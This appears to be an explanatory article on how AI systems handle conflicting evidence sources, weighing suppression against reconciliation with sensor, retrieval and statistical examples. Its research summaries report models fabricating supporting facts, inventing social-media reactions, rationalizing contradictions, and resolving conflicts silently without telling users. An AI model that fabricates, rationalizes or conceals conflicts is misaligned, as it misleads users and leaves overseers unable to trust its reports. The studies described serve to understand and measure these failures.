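# Suppressing a conflicting evidence source instead of making a model reconcile it

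## What it means to suppress a conflicting source

An AI system often draws on several evidence sources to answer one question. An evidence source, or channel, is any separate input that bears on the answer, such as an image, a sound recording, a sensor reading, a document, a user's statement, or what a model learned in training. Two sources conflict when they support answers that cannot both be true. The system's designer can then have it look for an answer that accounts for both sources, or can suppress one of them. Suppressing a source means removing or weakening it because of the conflict, so that the system never has to explain the contradiction.

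*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) gives an everyday example. A smartwatch's acceleration and rotation readings strongly indicate that the wearer is walking, but the wearer writes, "I'm sitting at my desk." Activity-tracking software then has to log something for that minute.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the case formally. A question (what is the user doing right now?) has a list of candidate answers. The sensor data support one answer, $a_s$. The user's claim supports an answer $a_u$, and the two sources conflict when $a_u \neq a_s$. What the model learned in training supports an answer $a_0$, the one it would give with no reading and no message. This answer can coincide with either of the others. If a model's training makes "sitting" its default guess, two sources contradict the sensor, and the designer may have noticed only one.

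Neither sensors nor people's own reports should always take priority. Sensors are noisy and sometimes break, and people misreport what they do because they misremember, want to look good, or want privacy. Zhang and colleagues argue that the right priority depends on the application: some systems should defer to the user's report, while a system that relies on physical sensing for safety or health should still give weight to the sensor data.

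### Possible responses to the disagreement

Suppose a motion classifier assigns 90% probability to walking and 10% to sitting. The designer estimates that messages like the wearer's are right 70% of the time, so the message gives sitting a 70% probability and walking 30%.

The software could average the two with equal weight, which gives 60% for walking. Or a language model could explain both by saying that the wearer walked back from a meeting, sat down, and wrote the message before the watch updated. Both methods are reconciliation, which means producing one answer or account meant to fit all the conflicting sources.

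Reconciliation is often the right thing to do. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, give the example of "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday". The statements look contradictory until one learns that Cassie buys the coffee for her coworkers. A program that discarded either statement would lose something true. Chan and colleagues contrast reconciliation with arbitration, where a system decides which statement to accept and which to discard. They count an explanation as successful if it doesn't contradict the first statement and the second statement follows from the two combined.

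The story about the meeting passes both tests, but it would also pass if there had been no meeting, because neither test checks whether the explanation is true. To find out, the software would need other evidence, such as the time stamps on the message and the motion data, which would support the story if they fit it. If the model wrote the story only because it makes the evidence fit together, the story is a rationalization. A rationalization plausibly explains an answer or a contradiction, but either the evidence does not support it or it was not the reason for the answer.

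With suppression, the software leaves out the message and logs walking at 90%, or leaves out the motion data and logs sitting at 70%. It can also suppress a source partially. If it cuts the message's weight to one fifth, the average comes to 78% for walking. This cut is suppression if the software makes it only when a message contradicts the watch. Disagreement itself is then a ground for exclusion, and the message counts least when it would have changed the result. Giving every message a weight of one fifth, whatever it says, is a general judgement about messages and not suppression.

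Deferral delays either the conflicting source or the answer. The software might show the model the message only after the model has judged the motion data alone and that judgement has been recorded. Or it might hold back the answer until a further check, such as another minute of motion data, has come in. Unlike a dropped source, a deferred one still reaches the model, although a judgement is already on record by then.

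The software could also decline to log anything, or ask the wearer, "Are you on the move right now?" Either response is abstention, which means declining to answer or act, or asking for clarification, because the evidence does not justify going on.

Finally, the software could tell the user or an overseer that the sources disagreed, which is called disclosure. For example, it might log "watch recorded walking, wearer reported sitting". An overseer is a person or monitoring system responsible for noticing when an AI system or its inputs go wrong.

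Whether to suppress a source from the model is a separate choice from whether to disclose it to a person. The software can withhold the wearer's message from the model and still print it beside the result with a flag. It can also give the model both sources and log only "walking, 60%". Someone reading that log cannot tell whether two strong sources conflicted or two weak sources each slightly supported walking, since both cases average out to 60%.

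*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes this second pattern as the usual one in systems that combine several kinds of input. The combined output hides whether the sources agreed. When engineers do measure conflict, they use the measurement inside the model to reweight inputs, abstain, or route a case elsewhere, and the user does not see it. So a design that never drops a source can still hide conflict from its users, and an objection to concealment does not by itself count against suppression.

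### Language models, multimodal models and retrieval

What "removing a source" involves depends on how the source gets into the system in the first place.

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing by having it predict the next word, or fragment of a word, and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to make accurate predictions more likely. After enough training, the model can complete sentences that call for facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example "The capital of Hungary is", which the model will probably continue with "Budapest". Researchers call what a model learned in training and stores in its weights its parametric memory.

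A model can also use facts from its prompt, or context, that never appeared in training. The prompt can hold the question, instructions, earlier conversation and pasted documents. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A reader might see a model trying to reconcile two sources there, although the written steps may not match the process that produced the answer.

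A multimodal model takes in more than one type of input, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video. A vision-language model, for example, takes images and text. The model converts each input into lists of numbers and combines them, a step called fusion. In some designs, each modality has its own classifier and a rule merges their predictions, so an engineer can read each prediction before the merger. Large pre-trained models have no such stage. Mishra and colleagues point out that these models form their internal representations before any prediction from a single modality exists. To learn what the image alone would have supported, an engineer has to test this separately, for instance by running the model again without the text.

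Engineers can build a dedicated encoder for the smartwatch's motion signals, or they can write the readings out as text and put them in a language model's prompt, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a common pattern. The choice affects what determines how much each source counts. Older context-aware systems combined sources using explicit rules, with weights that an engineer set or fitted to data. When a language model combines them, the weighting is a by-product of its training, and nobody can look it up in a settings file. Suppression is appealing partly because it moves this decision back into code that people can read.

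Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives the best matches to a language model, which can draw on them in its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced models of this kind, pairing the parametric memory of a trained language model with a searchable index of Wikipedia, which it called non-parametric memory. The approach is now common, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes that work this way (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*). RAG lets a system answer questions about events after its training ended, but it also brings in passages from outside sources that may contradict one another or the model.

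### Kinds of conflict

Researchers who study text and researchers who study images have sorted conflicts separately, and the two schemes fit together fairly well.

Modalities conflict when, for example, a photograph shows a dog but its caption reads "A photo of a cat". Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) use this example in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* and expect such mismatches in real deployments because sensors fail, people enter data wrongly, and attackers tamper with inputs. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) also covers conflicts over attributes (the text describes a red apple, but the image shows a green one) and relations (a cat on the table versus a cat on the floor).

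*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), introduced the standard scheme for language models, which sorts conflicts into context-memory, inter-context and intra-memory types.

A context-memory conflict is a contradiction between text in the prompt and the model's parametric memory. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the example of a document that correctly names Matt Garman as chief executive of Amazon Web Services when the model's outdated memory still has Andy Jassy. But a prompt could also say "The capital of Poland is London", in which case the model should rely on its memory. Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflict to these two causes, outdated memory and misinformation in the context. They criticize existing remedies for favoring one source or the other without considering which cause applies. A rule that always suppresses the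 same source, whether memory or the document, will get one of these two examples wrong.

An inter-context conflict is a contradiction between two pieces of evidence in the same prompt. In one of Cattan and colleagues' examples, a user asks when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out. One retrieved page gives April 4, 2017 as the date of the premiere and May 30 as the date of the last episode; another gives May 30 as the release date. The sensible response is to disregard the second page.

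Cattan and colleagues recommend that response only for some conflicts. When sources differ only because some are out of date, they want the model to prefer the recent ones. When sources report opposed opinions or research findings, they want it to describe the debate neutrally, because suppressing one side would misstate what is known. Other sources only appear to conflict. "CI" in police work can mean a confidential informant or a circle inspector, so two pages that expand it differently are both correct. They consider two answers compatible if one person could reasonably agree with both at once. Software that drops a page whenever two pages differ will discard good information.

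An intra-memory conflict is a conflict within a model's parametric memory. For example, a model may give one year when asked "When was the bridge finished?" and another when asked "In which year did builders complete the bridge?" *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes such inconsistency mainly to contradictory training data, and contrasts it with context-memory conflict, where users have some control because they can add text to the prompt. Intra-memory conflicts offer the fewest options for suppression. An engineer can leave a document out of a prompt or switch off a camera, but a memory has no separate input to remove, and both dates are stored in the same weights. At most, engineers can try to reduce a memory's influence while the model computes its answer.

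*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* combines the schemes by giving a multimodal model three sources: vision, text and prior knowledge. The 2026 paper studies conflicts between each pair of sources. Removing the text removes two of the three possible conflicts, but the image can still contradict the model's prior knowledge.

### The case for removal and the worry about it

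One argument for suppressing a source is that doing so removes a pressure on the model to rationalize. This concern predates AI. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that patients with certain brain lesions confabulate, sincerely giving fluent, fitting but false explanations of their own behavior. It also suggests that language models may do something structurally similar, since training rewards plausible text whether or not it reflects the actual causes. In *Hidden Conflicts*, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) report a related weakness in people without lesions, who find an inconsistency harder to detect once they have explained it. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes models that invent a story about the user to explain away a contradiction.

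Part of this claim is true by construction. If the wearer's message never reaches the model, directly or through some summary, the model cannot make up a meeting to explain that message. We still need evidence on whether models rationalize often enough, and harmfully enough, to justify withholding information from them. Suppression also requires a rule to detect the conflict and choose which source to drop. If that rule chooses badly, the model will reason coherently from the wrong input.

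A second argument for dropping sources concerns accuracy and does not depend on any explanation the model generates. *To Fuse or to Drop?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies emotion recognition from words, voice and face. It calls a conflict benign when the channels can still correct one another, as when a warm tone clarifies a neutral sentence. In a severe conflict, the channels contradict each other so strongly that combining them may amplify the error, so the paper proposes letting the system rely on a single channel. Its example is sarcasm, where kind words are spoken in an unkind voice.

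A system that drops the words of a sarcastic remark and keeps the voice may label the emotion correctly, but it loses the clash between words and voice that marked the remark as sarcastic. Removing a source can also hide a real anomaly. The smartwatch and its wearer might disagree because the motion sensor is faulty, someone else has borrowed the watch, or another person is writing from the wearer's account. In each case the disagreement could be the first sign that something is wrong. If the software drops the message and tells no one, the log entry for that minute is "walking, 90%", the same as if the wearer had gone for a walk.

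## What models do when they are pressed to reconcile

The case for sparing a model from contradictions assumes that models rationalize them often enough to matter. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) comes closest to testing this assumption.

The experiment used 200 factual questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Each question came with a document that gave a false but plausible answer, such as the name of a different real film director. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the last two each with built-in reasoning on and off. These eight configurations produced about 4,800 responses.

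Each model answered each question under three prompts. In the first, the conversation already included the model's own answer, and the user then cited a source with a different answer and told the model to think step by step. The second told the model to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The third told it to answer from the document alone. Each time, the model wrote its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

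### The same reasoning for opposite answers

Sometimes a model accepted the false answer under one of the first two prompts and rejected it under the other. Jeripity Venkata found 71 of these flip pairs, all on obscure questions, and checked whether the reasoning had changed along with the answer. The check first stripped out phrases like "the document says", then converted each piece of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

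$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Two texts with the same vector score 1, and texts with nothing in common score close to 0.

A model's reasoning changed only slightly more when its answer reversed between the two prompts than when its answer stayed the same. The average similarity was 0.784 for flip pairs, where the answer reversed, and 0.817 for pairs where it did not. For reasoning about unrelated questions, the average was 0.140.

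One flip pair came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning off. The false document described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, as a politician. Under both prompts, Claude wrote that Seki was an astronomer who co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and taught guitar. Under the first prompt, it reconciled this with the document by suggesting, without evidence, that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and it went along with the document. Under the second, it rejected the document.

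This pattern fits one part of the definition of rationalization, an explanation that did not drive the answer, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The two prompts gave opposite advice about whether to trust the document, so a model could reasonably weigh the same facts differently. A careful person would probably also list the same facts about Seki both times. Vectors of this kind mostly capture what a text is about, so a statement and its denial can score as very similar.

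GPT-4o's reasoning was clearly less similar when its answer flipped, by 0.132 on average over 12 flip pairs. It tended to state specific facts under the first prompt and disclaim specific knowledge under the second. None of the other models showed a reliable difference, but each had only 3 to 13 flip pairs, too few to rule one out.

The confidence ratings carried some information that the arguments lacked. On obscure questions, models gave higher ratings when they had known the fact beforehand, and they followed the document more often when their ratings were low. Jeripity Venkata therefore recommends that people monitoring a model look at its confidence rather than its argument. But prior knowledge explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, so an overseer would learn little from any single rating.

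### How often models invented support

Models can also rationalize by making up facts. The study searched the 2,263 responses that followed a false document for cases where the model claimed to know the false answer independently of the document. For example, after one document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska, but no such village exists.

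The search flagged 15.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's responses, 6.2% of GPT-4o's, 5.6% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off, and 5.4% of DeepSeek V3's. The other four models ranged from 3.6% to 4.9%. These figures are upper bounds, because a manual review found that about 40% of the flags were false alarms. Correcting for this lowers Llama's figure to about 9% and would put every other model below 4%.

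The rates may be too low in another respect, because about two thirds of the responses searched came from the prompt that told the model to use only the document, where it had no contradiction to settle. If every flagged response came from the other two prompts, the rate under those prompts would be about a third for Llama and at most about a quarter for any other model, before removing false alarms.

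Either way, models made something up in a minority of responses. On obscure questions under the first prompt, 22% to 51% of responses, depending on the model, matched neither the true answer nor the false one. Many of these were hedges, though Gemini sometimes made up a third answer.

### When looking for an explanation is good reasoning

None of those prompts asked the model to reconcile the two claims. Chan and colleagues did ask for this, and they regard it as a skill models should have. They describe a friend who claims to love French food but avoids the local French restaurants. Few people would conclude that the friend is lying. He may like only home cooking, or not want to admit that the restaurants are too expensive. Chan and colleagues also point out that some American courts read a statute's provisions as compatible wherever they can.

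People seem to prefer reasoning this way. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird argue that when people find an inconsistency in their beliefs, they usually care more about explaining it than about changing their beliefs as little as possible, which is what a traditional view says they should do. Suppose you believe that pressing a switch turns on a lamp, but someone presses it and the lamp stays dark. Most people would suspect a dead bulb rather than deny that anyone pressed the switch. That explanation keeps both observations and gives up the general rule that the switch always works.

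*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports user studies that support this. Participants explained inconsistencies themselves in one study and received explanations from a source described as trustworthy in another. In both, they mostly changed more beliefs than consistency required, and they tended to revise general rules and keep specific facts. On one type of problem, over 90% of participants did so. These results show what kinds of explanation people find satisfying, but such explanations can still be false.

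Chan and colleagues tested models on 275 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 human annotators. "Contradiction" was the most common label for every pair but was never unanimous, and on average 62% of annotators chose it. These contradictions were therefore unusually likely to be only apparent. The researchers asked 13 models (five from the Qwen3.5 family, five from Gemma 4, and three versions of GPT-5.6) for a one-sentence explanation of each pair. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, then scored the explanations for the 195 pairs that it considered contradictory.

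Success rates ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model without a reasoning step to 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol with one. Most explanations were consistent with the first sentence, but those that failed usually did not make the second sentence follow. In one pair, the first sentence describes a group that cooked all its food in a single large clay pot, and the second mentions multiple clay pots. GPT-5.6 Sol explained that the pot wore out and the group replaced it several times. In a weaker attempt, Qwen3.5-9B only restated that the group shared one pot.

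Among responses with a reasoning step, doubling the length of the output was associated with 44% lower odds of success, after adjusting for which model wrote the explanation and how many annotators saw a contradiction. That is equivalent to a drop from a 50% chance of success to about 36%. Some Qwen3.5 models found a promising explanation within the first 6% or 7% of their output and then kept redrafting it.

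All 13 models did better with the reasoning step than without it, although GPT-5.6 Sol gained only half a percentage point. Some pairs may be harder in ways that the annotators' votes do not capture, which would lead to both longer reasoning and more failures.

Chan and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-2B on the task, rewarding it for successful explanations, then tested it on murder mysteries that it had to solve without a reasoning step. Its accuracy rose from 38% to as much as 43%. This small gain on one model is weak evidence that practice at reconciling statements can help with other reasoning.

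The success rates should be discounted somewhat. Two of the researchers rated 104 explanations and agreed on 79. The judge model passed 21 of those 79, but the two researchers accepted only 12 of the 21. Explanations were also scored without regard to whether they were true, so GPT-5.6 Sol got full credit for its worn-out pot explanation, although neither sentence mentions wear. Chan and colleagues treat such explanations as hypotheses that still need checking.

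### Is pressure the cause?

The prompt in that experiment required an explanation and did not let the model reply that the sentences conflict. If models rationalize mainly because they have to produce something, a designer could let them decline and leave all the evidence in place. Several experiments have varied only whether the model may answer "I don't know."

In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) gave 11 models questions they could not answer, requests that needed clarification, and draft solutions to check for errors. Some prompts ended with an instruction not to do the appropriate thing, such as "Do not refuse to answer or claim insufficient information." With such instructions, accuracy fell significantly in eight models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.20, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-80B Thinking and GPT-5.4. Some prompts also threatened the model, for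 instance with shutdown, but the threat alone had almost no effect, and accuracy recovered in all eight models when Kumar removed the instruction and kept the threat.

With both the threat and the instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from declining every unanswerable question to declining 16% of them. Declining was the correct response to those questions, so any model that obeyed the instruction had to lose points. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as before on answerable questions, so the instruction seems to have changed whether it answered without harming its ability to reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 largely maintained their overall performance, although both asked for clarification less often when told not to.

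An output format can put the same pressure on a model without any instruction. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) showed 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and asked them to describe how people had reacted. The models answered in free text, in a form where every field allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank, or in a form that required an answer in every field. The table gives, for six of the models, the percentage of responses that made up a reaction.

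| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Form with required answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

The required form accounts for nearly all of GPT-5.5's fabrication, and adding a single option removes it. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the required form every time and explained in prose why it could not fill it in, which is honest but would crash most software expecting a completed form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B made up reactions even in free text, where they could have declined.

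Models are better at declining unanswerable questions when the prompt says they may decline than when it doesn't mention declining. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on short simulated videos that hid the outcome the question asked about, for example behind a wall. The ordinary prompt did not mention abstention, while a second prompt told models to answer "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. With the second prompt, correct abstention rose from 30% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 9% to 57% for GPT-5 at medium reasoning. Most models lost little or no accuracy on videos that did show the outcome, but Gemma 4 E4B began declining about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Since the ordinary prompt never forbade abstention, the low starting rates reflect a default habit of answering, even in models such as Qwen3-VL 8B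 whose internal activations indicated that evidence was missing.

These three experiments are about missing evidence, whereas a model with two conflicting sources has two possible answers to give. The results for conflicts are more mixed. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models contradictory information from different kinds of sources, then repeated the test with "Can't be answered" as an extra option. Most models still picked a side in the majority of cases, although they had too little information to settle the conflict. Eleven of the 13 also kept the same ranking of source types as when they had to choose. Being forced to choose therefore cannot fully explain why models pick a side.

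*When Specifications Conflict* (2026) tested models on prompts containing two incompatible specifications of what to do, and varied only whether the models were allowed to answer "uncertain". Models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5-nano sometimes used the option, but how often depended on the conflict. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) describes a retrieval system that can route a question away from its text generator when the evidence is too uncertain. Without this routing, its hallucination rate on ambiguous questions rose from 34.8% to 54.1%. Some of that difference may arise because the system cannot hallucinate on questions it doesn't answer.

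The wording of the request also matters. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) found that most models gave better answers and identified more conflicts when the prompt explicitly asked them to point out conflicting answers. This prompt presses a model to address the contradiction, but not to explain it. Models rarely report conflicts unprompted. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found that five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, acknowledged conflicting instructions in 72% of direct checks but in only 22% of ordinary answers.

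### The missing comparison

Existing studies come close, but none appears to compare removing a conflicting source with asking the model to reconcile it on the same items. That comparison would directly test the reason for suppressing the source.

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 cases of conflicting evidence and found that even strong models struggled with them. When one piece of evidence contained plausible misinformation, GPT-5 reached the right answer 61.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6%. The researchers also ran Llama 3.1 8B on each piece of evidence separately to study its internal activations and steer it toward using all the evidence more evenly. They did not compare its answers with and without the conflicting piece, although they had many of the materials needed to do so.

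*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) comes close to testing reconciliation. One of its prompts gives the model only an image, and another adds text that may contradict the image. But the second prompt tells the model to prioritize the image if the two conflict. This tests whether the model can follow a priority rule, which does not require finding an account that fits both.

A direct test could use the smartwatch that records walking while its wearer reports sitting. One version of each item would give the model only the motion data. A second would add the wearer's message and ask what the wearer was doing, and a third would ask for an account that fits both sources. A fourth would make the same request as the third but allow the model to reply that the sources conflict. Researchers would need to know what the wearer was actually doing and include cases where both sources were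 right, as in the story about the walk back from a meeting. They could then count the wrong answers and invented details in each version.

If models invented a lot in the third version and very little in the fourth, a sentence of permission would solve the problem, and the designer could keep the wearer's message. If they still invented a lot in the fourth, the case for removing the message would be much stronger, provided that the answers from motion data alone were accurate enough.

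## When leaving a source out beats combining it

The principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated in 1947, counts against suppressing any source because it requires a reasoner to take all the available relevant information into account. Schurz defends it in *The requirement of total evidence* as the best policy for forming beliefs. By this principle, activity-tracking software should not ignore a wearer's message just because it contradicts the watch.

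In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave the principle a mathematical basis by proving that an ideal reasoner never expects to decide worse by looking at free evidence first. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

The proof is short. A reasoner has to choose one act $A$ from several, and the value of each act, $U(A,S)$, depends on the true state of the world, $S$. Choosing now has an expected value of

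$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_A \sum_S P(S)\,U(A,S).$$

If the reasoner first makes an observation with possible results $e$, the expected value is

$$V_{\text{later}} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_A \sum_S P(S \mid e)\,U(A,S).$$

After any observation, the reasoner could still pick the act that looked best beforehand, and doing so every time would give exactly $V_{\text{now}}$. Picking the best act for each result does at least as well, so $V_{\text{later}}$ is never smaller than $V_{\text{now}}$. It is larger only if some possible result would change the choice.

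Suppose the smartwatch software scores 1 for a correct log entry and 0 for a wrong one. The motion data make walking 90% likely, so the software logs walking and is right 90% of the time. Now suppose it reads the wearer's messages, which are right 70% of the time and err independently of the watch. A message that reports sitting lowers the odds of walking from 9:1 to 27:7, a probability of 79%. The software still logs walking, so the message neither helps nor harms this decision. If messages were right 95% of the time, the same message would lower the probability of walking to 32%. The software would then log sitting, and its overall accuracy would rise to 95%.

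### Which assumptions fail

Suppose an engineer sets the software to treat messages as 95% reliable when they are really 70% reliable. The software follows every message and is right 70% of the time, but it would have been right 90% of the time without reading them.

Leaving a source out can improve results without contradicting Good's theorem, because the theorem calculates expected value with the reasoner's own probabilities. A reasoner with wrong assumptions about how each source fails can expect to benefit from evidence that in fact does harm. This is probably the best general argument for leaving a source out.

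Good also assumed that the reasoner updates its beliefs correctly, which trained systems often fail to do. Mishra and colleagues cite research showing that networks trained on several modalities often rely on whichever is easiest to learn, and can do worse than the best network trained on a single modality. Some vision-language models answer mostly from language patterns and largely ignore the image. More text could make such a model worse at using an image that already contained the answer.

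A source can also be worth leaving out if its sensor costs too much or its analysis arrives too late to use. For example, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as good at interpreting unusual scenes but too slow for real-time control. Waymo's driverless taxis use a faster system to steer and brake.

Finally, observing must not itself affect which choices would succeed. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false as Good stated it and examines the proof's assumptions. There can also be reasons unrelated to accuracy for excluding information. Schurz discusses anti-discrimination demands about the use of an applicant's sex, which seem to conflict with the principle.

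Even with these failures, disagreement alone is not a reason to drop a source. An ideal reasoner would treat the disagreement as further evidence about which source was wrong, and might give one source almost no weight. Suppression is statistically sound when a simple rule for dropping sources comes close to the ideal reasoner's result.

### Two thermometers

The usual way to combine measurements is precision weighting. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, and each reading counts in proportion to its precision:

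$$\hat{T} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the readings, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of their errors. If the errors are independent, average zero and have these standard deviations, adding a second thermometer always helps. For example, if the standard deviations are 1 and 3 degrees, the better thermometer alone has an error variance of 1, and the weighted combination has 0.9.

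But if an engineer believes that both thermometers have a standard deviation of 1, the formula weights them equally and the error variance rises to 2.5. Unplugging the worse thermometer would be better. Using only the better source beats weighting both equally whenever the worse source has more than three times the variance of the better one.

Suppose two thermometers really do each have a standard deviation of 1 degree, but one reads 20 degrees and the other reads 30. Precision weighting gives 25, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The combined estimate has a lower stated uncertainty than either reading alone, even though it is 5 thermometer standard deviations from both, because the formula doesn't account for the size of the disagreement.

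The formula leaves out the possibility of a fault. Suppose each thermometer has a 1% chance of being faulty, and a faulty one is equally likely to give any reading in a 100-degree range. Suppose also that the true temperature was equally likely to be anywhere in that range before the readings. There are four possibilities: both thermometers work, only the first works, only the second works, or neither does.

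If both thermometers work, ordinary error must have made their readings differ by 10 degrees, which is about 7 standard deviations of the difference between them. This is so unlikely that a fault is a far better explanation, even though faults are rare. The calculation gives a 49.75% chance that only the first thermometer works, the same chance that only the second does, and a 0.5% chance that neither does. The chance that both work is about 1 in 50 million. So the temperature is probably near 20 or near 30, and almost certainly not near 25.

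The same calculation supports averaging when the readings are close:

| Gap between readings (degrees) | Probability that both thermometers work |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 6 | 15% |
| 8 | 0.02% |

The probability falls below one half at a gap of about 5.4 degrees. A rule that averages the readings when the gap is smaller and separates them when it is larger would approximate the full calculation well. But this threshold depends on the assumed fault rate and error sizes, so it would be wrong if those assumptions were wrong.

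It is possible to know that one of two thermometers is faulty without knowing which to drop. If the software drops one at random, its estimate is about right half of the time and about 10 degrees off the other half. If it averages them, its estimate is about 5 degrees off every time. The better choice depends on what the temperature is for. If the harm from an error grows with its square, averaging is better, with an average squared error of about 26 compared with 51. If any error above 2 degrees ruins a batch of medicine, averaging almost always ruins it, while a random choice saves nearly half the batches. Waiting to fetch another thermometer would be better than either.

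Suppose a third thermometer of the same kind reads 21. The temperature could be near 30 only if the first and third thermometers were both faulty, and the odds against this are now about 2,200 to 1. The software can drop the reading of 30 and average the other two.

These odds depend on the thermometers failing independently. If the first and third hang on the same cold wall, and half of the first one's faults affect the third in the same way, their agreement is much weaker evidence. The odds against 30 then fall from 2,200:1 to 2:1. An engineer who goes with the majority without checking for shared faults will drop the only good thermometer far more often than expected.

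### When both sources are right

Two thermometers might also disagree because one hangs in the sun and the other in the shade. Dropping either one would then lose a correct measurement.

People face this problem whenever they see and hear something at once. Mishra and colleagues cite experiments in which people combined sight with touch or hearing and gave more weight to the more reliable sense. When the two signals differed greatly, people stopped combining them and treated them as having separate causes. This is why a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet's mouth, but would not if the puppet sat across the room.

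In 2007 Konrad Körding and colleagues published a causal inference model of this behavior. Suppose someone sees a flash and hears a click. The person's visual system gives a position $x_v$ and the auditory system gives a position $x_a$. These have either one cause, $C=1$, or two, $C=2$. If $p_c$ is the probability of a common cause before seeing or hearing anything, then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(C=1 \mid x_v,x_a) = \frac{p(x_v,x_a \mid C=1)\,p_c}{p(x_v,x_a \mid C=1)\,p_c + p(x_v,x_a \mid C=2)\,(1-p_c)}.$$

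The model estimates the click's location twice, once assuming that the sight and sound had a common cause and once assuming separate causes. The first estimate combines sight and sound, weighting each by its precision, and the second uses sound alone. The final estimate averages the two, weighting each by the probability of its assumption.

Suppose location estimates have a standard deviation of 2 degrees for vision and 8 degrees for hearing, and a flash and a click in an 80-degree field have an even chance of sharing a cause. If they seem to be 5 degrees apart, the probability of a common cause is 76%, and the model places the click 1.4 degrees from the flash. If they seem to be 30 degrees apart, the probability falls to 0.5%, and the model leaves the click almost exactly where the person heard it.

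Unlike suppression, this keeps both measurements. Vision no longer influences the estimated position of the click, but it still gives the position of the flash. The equivalent in the smartwatch example would be to consider that the watch and the message describe different people, perhaps because someone borrowed the watch. Software that can log only one activity for one person cannot record that possibility.

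The human solution may be hard to apply to AI. Mishra and colleagues point out that it assumes separate estimates from each source and direct experience of how reliable each is. A large multimodal model may have neither.

### The validation gate

Many tracking and navigation systems use their past data as a third source of evidence. A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity, such as an aircraft's position, by repeatedly predicting the next reading and correcting its estimate when the reading arrives. Engineers often add a validation gate, which rejects any reading too far from the prediction.

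For a single quantity, let $\hat{z}$ be the predicted reading and $z$ the actual one. $P$ is the variance of the prediction's error, as the filter calculates it, and $R$ is the variance of the sensor's error. The gate finds the gap between reading and prediction, squares it, and divides by the variance it should expect:

$$d^2 = \frac{(z-\hat{z})^2}{P+R}$$

The filter rejects the reading if $d^2$ is above a threshold. A threshold of 9 allows gaps of up to 3 standard deviations. If the filter's variances are right and its errors are normally distributed, this threshold rejects only about 1 good reading in 370.

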